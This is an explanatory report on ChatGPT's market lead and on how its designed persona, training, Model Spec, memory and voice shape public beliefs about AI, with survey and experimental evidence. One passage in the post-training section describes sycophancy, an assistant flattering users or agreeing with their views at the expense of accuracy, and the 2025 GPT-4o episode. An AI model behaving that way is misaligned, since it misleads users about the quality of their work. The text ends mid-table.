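# How ChatGPT shapes what the public expects of AI and demands of AI safety

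## ChatGPT and how it came to stand for AI

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the US company OpenAI that replies to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. OpenAI released it as a website in November 2022 and added phone apps the following year. Its replies come from a large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. OpenAI then trains the model further to behave like a helpful assistant. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI put its audience at 1.2 billion people a week, up from 900 million in February, according to TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). Many of their requests are ordinary. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own breakdown, in which practical advice is the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, and coding help makes up only 4.6%.

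Artificial intelligence is much older than ChatGPT and covers far more, from spam filters to weather forecasting. But ChatGPT was the first AI system that many people knowingly talked to, and it may well have shaped their idea of the whole field, including its dangers and what should be done about them.

That suspicion is a chain of separate claims. Designers at OpenAI decide how the assistant talks and what it refuses to do. People who use it, or hear about it, form beliefs about what AI is and what it can do. Those beliefs influence their opinions about whether AI is welcome and which risks are serious. Some opinions become demands for protection, and companies or legislatures sometimes respond with a product change or a law. Any link may turn out to be weak. A person can like ChatGPT and fear AI for unrelated reasons, such as a film, a news story about job cuts or a warning from the head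 of an AI company. Influence can also run in the other direction, as when a company redesigns its assistant because users complained.

Five terms need defining first. An assistant's *persona* is the steady character it presents through its name, tone, self-description, refusals and default style. For example, a chatbot may stay patient and upbeat through the tenth question about a tax form. A *mental model* is a person's working picture of what a system is and how it will behave. Someone who turns the thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm a room faster believes that a higher setting makes heat come out faster, which is wrong for most heating systems. A *folk theory* is an informal explanation that users build for how an opaque system works, such as the belief among people who post on social media that the site shows posts with links to fewer people. A *frame* is a way of presenting a subject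 that stresses some of its causes, risks or remedies over others. A newspaper can present pupils' use of chatbots as a cheating problem or as free tutoring. A *safety demand* is a protection people ask for in survey answers, complaints, lawsuits, campaigns or votes, such as an age check that a parent writes to a company to request.

### How large ChatGPT's lead is

A dominant product is the one with the largest share of use in its category, or the one people think of first. These may be different products, and even use is hard to measure. The main estimates from 2026 all rank ChatGPT first among chatbots, but they put its share anywhere from under half of the market to more than four fifths.

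In February 2026, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 American adults which chatbots they ever use (*ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026). Of these adults, 44% said they use ChatGPT, 24% Google's Gemini and 6% Anthropic's Claude. ChatGPT leads in every age group, though its use falls from 61% of adults under 30 to 19% of those aged 65 and over. Its use has grown quickly, from 18% of adults in July 2023 to 34% in early 2025 and 44% in 2026. Before the 2026 survey, Pew changed its question from "have you ever used" to "do you ever use", which if anything should have lowered the latest figure.

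Sensor Tower (2026), a company that estimates app and web traffic, measures each service's share of the worldwide audience for AI assistants, counting unique users across phone app and website. eMarketer's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* reports that ChatGPT's share on this measure fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026 and was 46.4% by May, against 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. The data firm Similarweb counts website visits instead. Its *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT falling from about 76% of visits in June 2025 to about 53% in May 2026. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) extends the Similarweb count to October.

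The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that adds phone-app sessions to website visits. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports Graphite's September count of 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions out of 76 billion across ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek. No rival reached 10%. An earlier edition, Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, describes the method.

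| Source | What it counts | Period | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults who say they ever use it | February 2026 | 44% of adults |
| eMarketer, from Sensor Tower | Unique monthly users, app and web, worldwide | May 2026 | 46.4% |
| Similarweb | Visits to AI websites, worldwide | May 2026 | about 53% |
| Momentic, from Similarweb | Visits to the websites of seven chatbots | October 2026 | 56.6% |
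| EconoTimes, from Graphite | Website visits plus app sessions, six chatbots | September 2026 | over 81% |
| Graphite | Website visits plus app sessions, five chatbots | October to December 2025 | 89.4% |

Some of the gap arises because one figure counts people and the other counts sessions, and ChatGPT's users spend longer with it. *State of AI 2026*, Sensor Tower's summary of its own report (Huang, 2026), puts average use at about 215 minutes a month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. eMarketer gives ChatGPT 1.1 billion monthly users, and Digital Applied (2026) gives Claude about 245 million. Both numbers imply a total audience of about 2.4 billion, so Gemini's share would be roughly 660 million people. Multiplying each audience by its average minutes gives ChatGPT about 71% of the time spent on the three services, compared with about 55% of their combined users. This estimate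 is rough, since the minutes may not cover both app and website, but it is much closer to Graphite's figure.

ChatGPT's lead over its rivals is mostly on phones, so counts of website visits miss most of it. By Momentic's figures, ChatGPT's website drew 6.05 billion visits in October, about a tenth of the sessions that Graphite found across web and app in September. For the five rivals on Graphite's list, the website share is closer to a third. World Bank researchers list mobile apps, company deployments and use through other software among the things that web traffic cannot capture. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, from a team at the OECD, has the same limitation because it counts visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites.

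Adding the apps introduces a different distortion. A website visit lasts until the visitor has been inactive for 30 minutes, while an app session is any stretch of time with the app open. Someone who picks up the phone to ask ChatGPT five things in half an hour can generate five sessions, while the same person at a laptop generates one visit. This favours whichever service people use most on their phones. Graphite also could not check Similarweb's app data, although it tested the web data against eight sites' own records and found a median correlation of 0.86. Its chief executive, Ethan Smith, who wrote the study, discloses a financial interest in showing that AI and search are large and growing, because Graphite sells services related to both. Graphite's list of six also leaves out Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, which 17% and 14% of American adults use.

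Sensor Tower's total of 2.4 billion seems to add together the audiences of all the assistants, which would count a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. Many people do use both. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 49% of adults use a chatbot, but the shares for the seven chatbots listed add up to 116% of adults, so users have more than two chatbots each on average. ChatGPT's share can therefore fall even if none of its users leave, because some of them start using another assistant as well. The fall would be steeper using Google's own numbers. Google announced more than 750 million monthly Gemini users in February (Fortune, 2026), well above what Sensor Tower's share implies for May.

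Some users left ChatGPT, or at least deleted the app. Huang attributes Gemini's rise largely to its inclusion on Android phones and in Google's other services, and part of Claude's to a political dispute. After OpenAI reached an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined a partnership with the department, removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose to roughly 200% above average in the week of 9 to 15 March. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, but ChatGPT has led every day since.

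The number of people using an assistant is more relevant to public opinion than the number of sessions. More people use ChatGPT than any rival, and more use it than a year ago, but it is no longer close to being the only assistant people know. Its reach is not global either, since China blocks it. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimates that 100 to 200 million people outside China use AI each month without using ChatGPT.

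### How one product comes to define a category

Marketing scholars have long noticed that the first successful brand in a market often keeps outselling later ones. *Consumer Preference Formation and Pioneering Advantage* (Carpenter and Nakamoto, 1989) offers an explanation that holds even when switching is easy. Before a new kind of product exists, buyers do not know what they want from it. They learn by trying the pioneer, and come to prefer roughly its mixture of qualities. They also associate the pioneer with the category more strongly than any other brand. Later brands then look like copies if they resemble it, or like departures from what the product should be if they differ. Carpenter and Nakamoto supported this explanation with two experiments that traced how people's preferences formed. It fits chatbots better than the usual explanations, which are that the first brand takes the best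 position or that customers find switching a nuisance, because anyone can paste the same question into a rival chatbot.

The other half of the explanation is psychological. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and others showed that people see some members of a category as better examples of it than others. Americans judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is, agree faster that a robin is a bird, and name typical birds early when they list birds. Psychologists call the clearest example of a category, or the set of features typical of it, a *prototype*. Typicality also affects what people infer about the rest of a category. In *Inductive Judgments about Natural Categories* (1975), Lance Rips told people that one species of animal on an island had a contagious disease and asked how many animals of the other species would have it too. People expected the disease to spread further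 when the infected species was a typical one.

If people treat ChatGPT as the typical AI, much as they treat the robin as the typical bird, then a fault in ChatGPT should readily affect their opinion of AI in general, while a fault in, say, a medical scanner's software should do little to their opinion of ChatGPT. OpenAI's design choices would then have a disproportionate influence on the whole field's reputation.

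This doesn't apply neatly to ChatGPT, which was far from the first chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which imitated a therapist, dates from the 1960s, and Apple put its assistant Siri on phones in 2011. *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used historical records to show that almost half of true pioneers failed, and that the companies that led their markets early on had entered, on average, 13 years after the pioneer. People tend to call the winner "first" in hindsight. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), a market analysis by the consultancy Charles River Associates, credits ChatGPT's success to first-mover advantage, scale and continuous innovation, but gives no way to separate their effects. The psychological argument, however, probably depends on which example people met first, not which reached the market first. For most people, the first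 conversational AI that seemed able to discuss anything was ChatGPT.

There is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT is the prototype for chatbots, a narrower category than AI, and some of it comes from how pollsters word their questions. From 2023 to 2025, Pew Research Center tracked chatbots mainly by asking about ChatGPT by name. When it asked about chatbots as a category in 2024 and 2026, it listed ChatGPT first, describing "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot".

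### What Americans think of first

ChatGPT could stand for chatbots without standing for AI as a whole. The most direct test of whether it stands for AI is an open question, which people answer in their own words. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked all 5,119 respondents to a survey what type of AI first comes to mind. In the published order, this question comes before any that names ChatGPT, so the survey itself had not suggested the answer. Researchers call whatever people name first in reply to such a question *top of mind*.

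Chatbots came first with 29%. Robots and science fiction followed with 8%, images and videos with 7%, and generative AI and large language models with 6%. A miscellaneous group made up 16%, 8% gave no answer, and no other category passed 4%.

The full list of coded answers has no separate line for "ChatGPT". *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) explains that the 29% combines people who mentioned chatbots in general with people who named a particular brand. ChatGPT is likely to make up a large part of the group because it is by far the most used brand, but the published results don't show how large. Its top-of-mind share is at most 29%, leaving aside any stray mentions coded elsewhere.

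That ceiling is lower than claims that ChatGPT is synonymous with AI would suggest. About seven in ten Americans thought of something other than a chatbot or gave no answer, and fewer people named any chatbot than use ChatGPT. Still, chatbots were by far the most common answer, and adding images, videos and generative AI brings the share who thought first of the kinds of products that became famous after 2022 to 42%.

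In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results and 44% said they use ChatGPT, yet only 3% named search engines when asked for a "type" of AI. AI doorbells are in 18% of homes and AI vacuum cleaners in 13%, but neither product has its own category in the coded answers. Exposure alone does not make a product the one people think of first. Chatbots may come to mind more easily because users address them by name and remember conversations with them, which they can't do with a search summary. Or people may think of the summary as part of Google and so never consider it when asked about AI.

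### The kinds of AI that a chat window hides

Picturing AI as something to talk to has consequences, whichever company makes it. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, a paper at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue that the chat format is a harmful choice and that companies could have made a different one. In their account, the release of ChatGPT led the public to see conversation as the standard form of AI. Before that, most AI came as specialised tools that didn't converse. Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, FourCastNet, which forecasts weather, and AmpliGraph, which finds new connections in databases of known facts. They also cite low-cost robots that people build and program themselves, and a robot system that can grasp objects and open doors for older or disabled people.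 Few people seem to think of such tools first, since medicine drew 1% in Pew's coding and driverless cars less than half a percent.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that chatbot use reinforces itself. A search engine gives readers a list of sources to compare, but a chatbot gives them one fluent answer, and they cannot see which views or facts it left out. Because the exchange is set up as a cooperative conversation, challenging the answer feels out of place, and the "I" in the reply suggests that somebody has already done the thinking. People check less as a result. Employers then start to expect chatbot use, and some reward sheer volume of it, which raises use further. Money and talent go to general-purpose chatbots and their data centres, and specialised alternatives become harder to find, which reinforces the cycle. To break it, Ghosh and colleagues propose other kinds of interface, such as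 sliders, simulations and editors that show users how the output changes with the input, and public money for tools that do one job.

The paper assembles other people's findings into a causal chain but does not test the chain as a whole, and it acknowledges that the long-term effects of chatbots on thinking and work still need study. It also acknowledges that conversation helps some people, including language learners and people with certain disabilities. It separates faults of the language model, such as invented facts, from faults of the interface and of the way companies deploy it, and a fair number of the harms it describes would remain with a different interface. Pressure from employers explains only part of the growth in chatbot use, since 51% of chatbot users in Pew Research Center's survey use them for fun or entertainment. The paper supports its claim about the public imagination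 with counts of users, which do not show how people picture AI. The open-ended question is better evidence, and it supports a weaker version of the claim, in which conversation is the most common picture of AI but not the majority's.

The weaker version still matters for safety. If people ask for protection against the AI they have in mind, a public that pictures a chatbot will tend to ask for safeguards for conversations, such as warnings, age limits or better answers to someone in distress. It will be slower to ask about software that scores loan applications or matches faces in a crowd, because those systems never talk to the people they affect. Lawmakers who follow public demand closely would also be slower to address those systems.

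### The films came first

A serious competing explanation is that the public got its picture of AI from stories, long before November 2022. The 8% who answered with robots and science fiction in 2026 included people who named *The Terminator* (1984) and *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

Earlier surveys give the rival view more support than that 8% does. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) asked a representative sample of British adults what AI was. 42% could give a plausible definition, and 25% thought it meant robots. Respondents also reacted to eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four gloomy. The stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only two of the eight drew more excitement than concern, so the unease was there three years before ChatGPT launched. Americans also had some prior awareness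 of AI. In December 2022, two weeks after the launch, Pew Research Center found that 85% had heard at least a little about it.

The gap between the 25% in Britain and the 8% in the United States does not show that chatbots have displaced robots in people's idea of AI, because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. One asked people to explain AI, and the other asked for the first type that came to mind. Pew first asked its open question in 2026, so there is no earlier American figure to compare. Robots may have faded because of ChatGPT, or they may never have been the first thing that most Americans thought of.

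A second set of answers gives some evidence that the meaning of "AI" did shift. In December 2022, 28% of Americans believed they interacted with AI at least several times a day. That share fell to 22% by February 2024, even though chatbot use was rising, and then rose to 36% by February 2026. Phones and banks did not stop using AI in 2023. One explanation for the drop is that people who used to count their map app or film recommendations as AI had begun to reserve the term for chatbots, which they did not yet use every day. Pew Research Center does not offer this explanation, and the drop could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if chatbots were becoming people's main example of AI.

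The two accounts are compatible. The computer in *2001* is a calm voice that answers questions and turns against the crew, so talking machines existed in fiction before they became products. Someone can name ChatGPT when a pollster asks about AI and still draw their fears from *The Terminator*, and pollsters would not learn this by asking about first associations. Ghosh and colleagues recall how troubled Weizenbaum was to see ordinary people credit ELIZA, his simple pattern-matching program, with understanding after very short exposure to it. That happened over half a century before ChatGPT and without a famous brand, which suggests that part of ChatGPT's apparent influence is an effect that any machine has when it answers in sentences.

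## How the assistant's personality is designed and what people infer from it

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA its therapist's manner with a short script. ChatGPT's manner comes from the replies OpenAI rewards in training, a rulebook it publishes, and product features around the model, such as memory and a voice. Users see only the resulting personality. Some of what they infer from it is right, and some is reasonable but wrong.

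### Training on preferred replies

A language model that has only learned to continue text has no settled character. If someone types the first lines of an angry letter, it continues the letter. Turning it into an assistant takes further training, called *post-training*. OpenAI described its method in 2022, some months before it released ChatGPT. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. Raters then ranked several of the model's replies to the same request. A separate model learned to predict these rankings, and OpenAI trained the language model to produce replies that the separate model scored highly.

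The persona therefore reflects the raters' tastes, so if they prefer patient and polite replies, everyone gets a patient and polite assistant. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed preference data of this kind and found that raters were also more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's stated views. Training on such data encourages *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, which became a public scandal in 2025 with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o model. A user who shows ChatGPT a business plan and gets an interested, encouraging reply could reasonably infer that the plan is good, because encouragement from a human adviser would be fair evidence of that. But ChatGPT would have given some of that encouragement whatever the plan was like.

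### The Model Spec

OpenAI describes the character it is aiming for in the Model Spec, a public document first issued in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each rule has a level of authority. Hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb, apply whatever the user says. Defaults apply unless someone asks for something else, and some are easier to override than others. A hint is enough to change the tone, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override the truthfulness default, because OpenAI does not want factual accuracy to depend on the mood of the conversation. OpenAI tries to resolve conflicts between rules in the text itself. For example, the rule in favour of warmth does not allow white lies, since a flattering untruth can work against the user.

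Earlier editions of OpenAI's Model Spec gave two accounts of the assistant that fit together awkwardly. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described the default style as warm, empathetic and helpful, while the October edition of the *Model Spec* (2025) described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool". People do not usually expect empathy from a tool, so a user who gets it might reasonably conclude that ChatGPT is something else.

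The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to the company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI has reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI dropped most of its rules on style and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI explains in its list of changes that it cut the style rules because style should depend more on each user's preferences. The new edition also instructs the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear.

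Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disagrees that the cuts were about style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that "love humanity" and "be curious" used to be whole sections, and argues that these are matters of character which OpenAI should have given more weight. Mowshowitz otherwise finds the new edition close to the old one, and contrasts both with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character more and rules of action less. The cuts also leave outsiders with less written detail to compare ChatGPT's default tone against.

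Hardly any ChatGPT users will read the Model Spec, and those who do could easily mistake it for a description of the product. OpenAI says the document usually describes how it wants its models to behave up to three months in the future, and that its models do not yet fully reflect it. Training sometimes lags behind a new rule, and sometimes teaches the model something unintended. The document also covers only the model, while users' experience also depends on the app's memory, monitoring and settings.

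### What users see, and what it suggests

ChatGPT usually gives one answer to a question, in an even, assured tone. Users can't see the views it left out or the full reasoning behind the answer. Some of OpenAI's models work through a problem in hidden text before they reply, and users see a summary at most. The 2025 Model Spec says OpenAI hides this text because it may contain material that breaks the company's own rules, and for competitive reasons. ChatGPT's tone owes a good deal to training, so it is a weaker sign of reliability than a person's tone. Users could still reasonably rely on it, because they are used to judging people by tone, and a colleague who is guessing usually sounds unsure.

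OpenAI has long displayed a line below the text box saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The line is true, but it is the same for a recipe and a drug dose, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Most users probably pay it little attention. A statement of uncertainty about a particular claim within an answer is more informative, and the 2025 Model Spec lists expressing uncertainty among the remedies for errors.

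When ChatGPT politely declines a request, sometimes giving a reason, users may infer that it has a conscience or that the company is censoring them. They can't easily tell where the refusal came from. In apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models, it may come from the developer's instructions, and OpenAI notes that users may not know these instructions exist. OpenAI also tries to avoid refusals based on mere disapproval. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the assistant should write it without first asking the user to justify the venture ethically. When users see ChatGPT turn down dangerous requests, they may also assume that someone has checked the answers it does give for safety, though nobody has.

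*Memory.* A user who mentioned a daughter's nut allergy in March may get a nut-free recipe in June. This suggests that ChatGPT knows the user, and it encourages the feeling of an ongoing relationship. It also suggests, often wrongly, that the memory is complete. When a single conversation grows too long for the model to process, ChatGPT drops part of it, and the user may not know which part. The October 2026 edition adds several pages on memory. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use past conversations where they help, avoid overgeneralising from them or giving away private information, and work the details in silently or naturally where possible. Silent use makes conversation smoother, but it also makes it harder for users to tell which facts about them shaped an answer.

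Since 2023 users have been able to talk with ChatGPT aloud. A voice has cues that text lacks, such as apparent age, sex, accent and mood, and listeners can hardly avoid picturing a speaker. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a voice called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like hers. Johansson had voiced an AI companion in *Her* (2013), a film about a man who falls in love with the software. The choice of voice therefore linked ChatGPT to that story, whether or not OpenAI intended it.

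In August 2025 OpenAI added a menu of ready-made personalities to ChatGPT, including a cynic and a nerd. Users who switch between them can see that the personality is a setting. But someone who picks one and keeps it may come to feel that it suits them, much as a friend would. Because of the menu and the new rule on style, two people who both think of ChatGPT when they hear "AI" may have rather different personalities in mind.

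OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. It labels them and places them apart from the answer. A user who sees an advert for running shoes under advice on knee pain could reasonably wonder whether the advertiser influenced the advice. OpenAI has committed to optimising replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. It has also promised never to use its hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the objectivity of answers. Both promises concern OpenAI's intentions, which users cannot check from inside a conversation.

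### Warmth without selfhood

In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (June 2025), Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the company's aim for ChatGPT's persona. Jang begins by noting that more and more users say talking to ChatGPT feels like talking to "someone". People have always treated objects as if they were human (*anthropomorphism*), naming their cars and feeling sorry for a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa. Jang writes that ChatGPT is different because it replies. It can also recall what a person told it and match their tone, which can feel like companionship to someone who is lonely.

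Jang then separates two questions. One is whether a model is in fact conscious, which Jang calls *ontological consciousness* and considers impossible to settle without clear tests that could prove the claim false. The other is how conscious the model seems, or *perceived consciousness*, which social scientists can study. The two can differ, since people who are certain that ChatGPT has no feelings may still become deeply attached to it. OpenAI gives priority to perceived consciousness because that is what affects users directly. The company can also partly control it, since how alive a model feels to users depends a lot on the examples, tone and limits that developers choose in post-training. Jang adds that a model built to appear conscious might pass virtually any test for consciousness.

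OpenAI wants ChatGPT's default personality to be warm and thoughtful without seeking emotional bonds or pursuing aims of its own. It accepts everyday words such as "think" and "remember" because they help people without technical training. It rules out a made-up life story, romantic interests, a fear of death or a drive for self-preservation, because these would invite "unhealthy dependence and confusion". Small talk is acceptable, so ChatGPT will probably say it is doing well when asked, since a reminder in every exchange that it has no feelings would be tiresome. Jang admits that the model apologises more often than OpenAI intended. She also admits that it often just said no when users asked whether it was conscious, although the Model Spec of the time called for a reply that acknowledged how unsettled the question is.

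Some of the criticism came from users who already had the kind of bond that Jang describes. One reader, signing as Starling, replied under the essay that the relationship arises in the exchange between person and machine, and that nobody had been confused about it. Starling argued that if the models have no inner life, OpenAI has no reason to interfere with what they produce, and if they are capable of meaningful interaction, OpenAI should let it unfold. The first part of this argument fails because a program without feelings can still affect the person reading its output, and because there is no natural version of ChatGPT for OpenAI to leave alone. The complaint about adults' freedom to choose is stronger, since Jang offers no evidence that backstories or romance cause dependence and only promises further research. OpenAI also gains when people enjoy coming back, so it has an interest in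 where the line between healthy warmth and unhealthy attachment is drawn.

Ghosh and colleagues' objection to the word "I", by contrast, implies that the line is already too generous. In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, notes the oddity that Google's Gemini used the same word in a reply denying that it had a self. Comșa argues that such flat denials most likely reflect the developer's training rather than a genuine self-assessment, so users can learn little from them about whether the system is conscious. Comșa wants developers to state the uncertainty openly, which is close to the reply OpenAI said it was aiming for.

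OpenAI's compromise depends on the factual assumption that a product can be warm without leading people to believe it has a mind. Psychologists call this belief *mind attribution*, which means crediting a system with mental capacities such as intention, memory or feeling.

### Machines, tools or companions

The most direct experiment on how descriptions of language models affect the mental capacities people attribute to them is in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. The researchers made three videos, each under five minutes long, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a complex thing by its physical workings, by what it is for, or by treating it as an agent with intentions. The machine video explained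 how a language model generates text, the tool video covered the tasks it is good for, and the companion video presented it as a possible social partner with intentions of its own. All three had the same narrator, graphics, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how models learn from data.

In November 2024 the researchers recruited 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing or AI and randomly assigned each to one of the videos or to no video. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Using statistical analysis, the researchers sorted the capacities into three groups. The cognitive group included reasoning, knowledge, memory, computation and intelligence. The emotional group included thoughts, intentions, beliefs, free will and self-awareness. The physiological group covered bodily states.

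People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 across the 40 capacities, against 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were higher for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physiological ones, which everyone rated near the bottom of the scale. The video had mentioned five of the capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers left those out, so viewers were doing more than repeating what they had just heard. They also rated language models as somewhat more human-like (2.62 against 2.15).

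The machine and tool videos had no detectable effect on mind attribution. For emotional capacities, this may be partly because ratings were already so low that they had little room to fall, but that cannot explain the cognitive ratings, which were in the upper half of the scale. Perhaps most people already thought of language models as machines or tools and so learned nothing new from those videos. However, people who saw the tool video reported more trust in the models' output than people who saw the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). Both the tool and machine groups felt more confident about getting a model to do what they wanted than people who saw no video, and the machine group also felt more positive about language models overall. Watching any of the videos made people more certain of their ratings of the models' minds.

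A second experiment, in August 2025, tested behaviour. Another 604 people saw one of the videos or none, and answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with a reply from a fictitious assistant named Theta. The researchers had generated these replies in advance with GPT-4o. Half of the replies were correct, and the other half contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that diving is possible and then that the authorities have banned it completely. The researchers counted how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

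On average, people agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and the video made no significant difference to this rate. Agreement was 85% with consistent replies and 62% with inconsistent ones. The drop was larger among people who had seen the machine video, from 87% to 57%. They accepted coherent replies as readily as anyone else and were warier only when a reply contained a visible fault. This caution is desirable, but it would not protect anybody from a coherent mistake, and invented facts usually come in coherent prose. People agreed with Theta no less often when it was wrong, and if anything more often (80% against 71%, a difference that just missed statistical significance).

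The companion video's effect on mind attribution appeared again in the second experiment, nine months after the first. Across all groups, ratings of cognitive capacities had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22 for the ten capacities that both experiments included, while ratings of emotional capacities had hardly changed.

### What five minutes can show

Because the researchers randomly assigned the videos, the experiments show that how someone describes a language model can cause people to see more of a mind in it. Surveys of ChatGPT users can't show this, since people who already believe in machine minds may choose to use the product more. But the researchers measured beliefs immediately after a single video and did not test whether the effect lasted until the next day. Some participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Outside the laboratory, people encounter many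 conflicting messages about AI, from sources they trust to different degrees.

The companion video also differs from ChatGPT in that its viewers hear a narrator call AI a companion, whereas ChatGPT's users experience a persona themselves, in some cases over hundreds of conversations. This could have a much stronger effect than a video, because people tend to believe what they have found out for themselves, or a weaker one, because they see the product fail. There is a hint of the weaker effect in the second experiment. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who rated the models' minds after working with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41) than those who rated them before (5.83). The tool group showed a similar drop, though there was no clear effect across all groups. The drop probably overstates what ordinary use would do, since Theta contradicted itself half of the time,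 far more often than a commercial assistant does.

The experiments also do not test OpenAI's aim of warmth without selfhood. The companion video portrayed language models as having intentions and agency, which is closer to what Jang wants to avoid than to a friendly tone. A fair test would compare a warm assistant that makes no claims about itself with a neutral one over months of real use.

### How many people think ChatGPT has experiences

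The most quoted figure on this subject comes from a survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, published in 2024, in which 67% of respondents credited ChatGPT with some degree of conscious experience. That figure includes everyone who did not rule it out, so it does not mean that two thirds believed ChatGPT was conscious. Chen and colleagues' low emotional ratings suggest that few people firmly believe this. Colombatto and Fleming's survey is also old for this field, and the version of ChatGPT that its respondents rated has since been replaced. Comșa reports a later estimate by Anthis and colleagues (2025), who found that about 20% of American adults think sentient AI already exists.

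In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, people who used ChatGPT more often rated it as more conscious. This could be because the persona makes people more likely to see a mind in ChatGPT over time, but it could equally be because people who sense a mind in it enjoy using it more. The finding is also somewhat at odds with the experiment in which working with Theta lowered some ratings, although those were ratings of intelligence and memory, not experience.

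People also credit much simpler machines with minds, as they did with ELIZA. Comșa cites a 2023 study in which most participants credited a robot vacuum cleaner, a voice chatbot and the earlier language model GPT-3 with at least a little consciousness.

### Which beliefs raise trust

People who attribute feelings to an assistant do not necessarily trust it more. In a 2025 study by Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming, 410 people rated the mental capacities of a language model, then made decisions that they could revise after seeing its advice. People who credited the model with more intelligence followed its advice more, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as emotion, followed it somewhat less. The researchers did not manipulate these beliefs, so the findings are correlational, and Comșa treats them cautiously.

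This finding agrees with the video experiment, which randomly assigned people to watch different descriptions of AI. The tool description produced the highest trust in a model's output and the companion description the lowest. People seem to want competence from a source of facts, and feelings do not add to it. They may even detract from it if people associate feelings with bias or moods. The same may not hold for people looking for comfort, which neither study tested. People who had seen the companion video still agreed with Theta's answers about as often as everyone else, so the lower trust they reported did not make them more cautious.

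### Which beliefs raise moral concern and fear

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026, released in December 2025), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues tried to separate autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Stories about AI usually combine the two. After three pilot studies on what the words mean to ordinary people, they ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information. An autonomous Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals, and when a cool breeze came in, it stopped its calculations to read about wind. A sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the same breeze. In the contrasting versions, Corion lacked these abilities.

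Participants rated Corion's mind, then answered questions about whether AI in general deserves respect and fair treatment, whether it may harm people, and whether governments should ban certain advanced forms of it. The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so some people read about a Corion with feelings but no independence, and others about the reverse.

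The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The values for the third and fourth experiments are converted from the published F statistics, and "n.s." marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Autonomy, exp. 1 (N = 254) | Sentience, exp. 2 (N = 256) | Autonomy, exp. 3 (N = 741) | Sentience, exp. 3 | Autonomy, exp. 4 (N = 1,451) | Sentience, exp. 4 |
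|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 | 0.82 | 2.49 | 0.71 | 1.97 |
| AI deserves good treatment | 0.44 | n.s. | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
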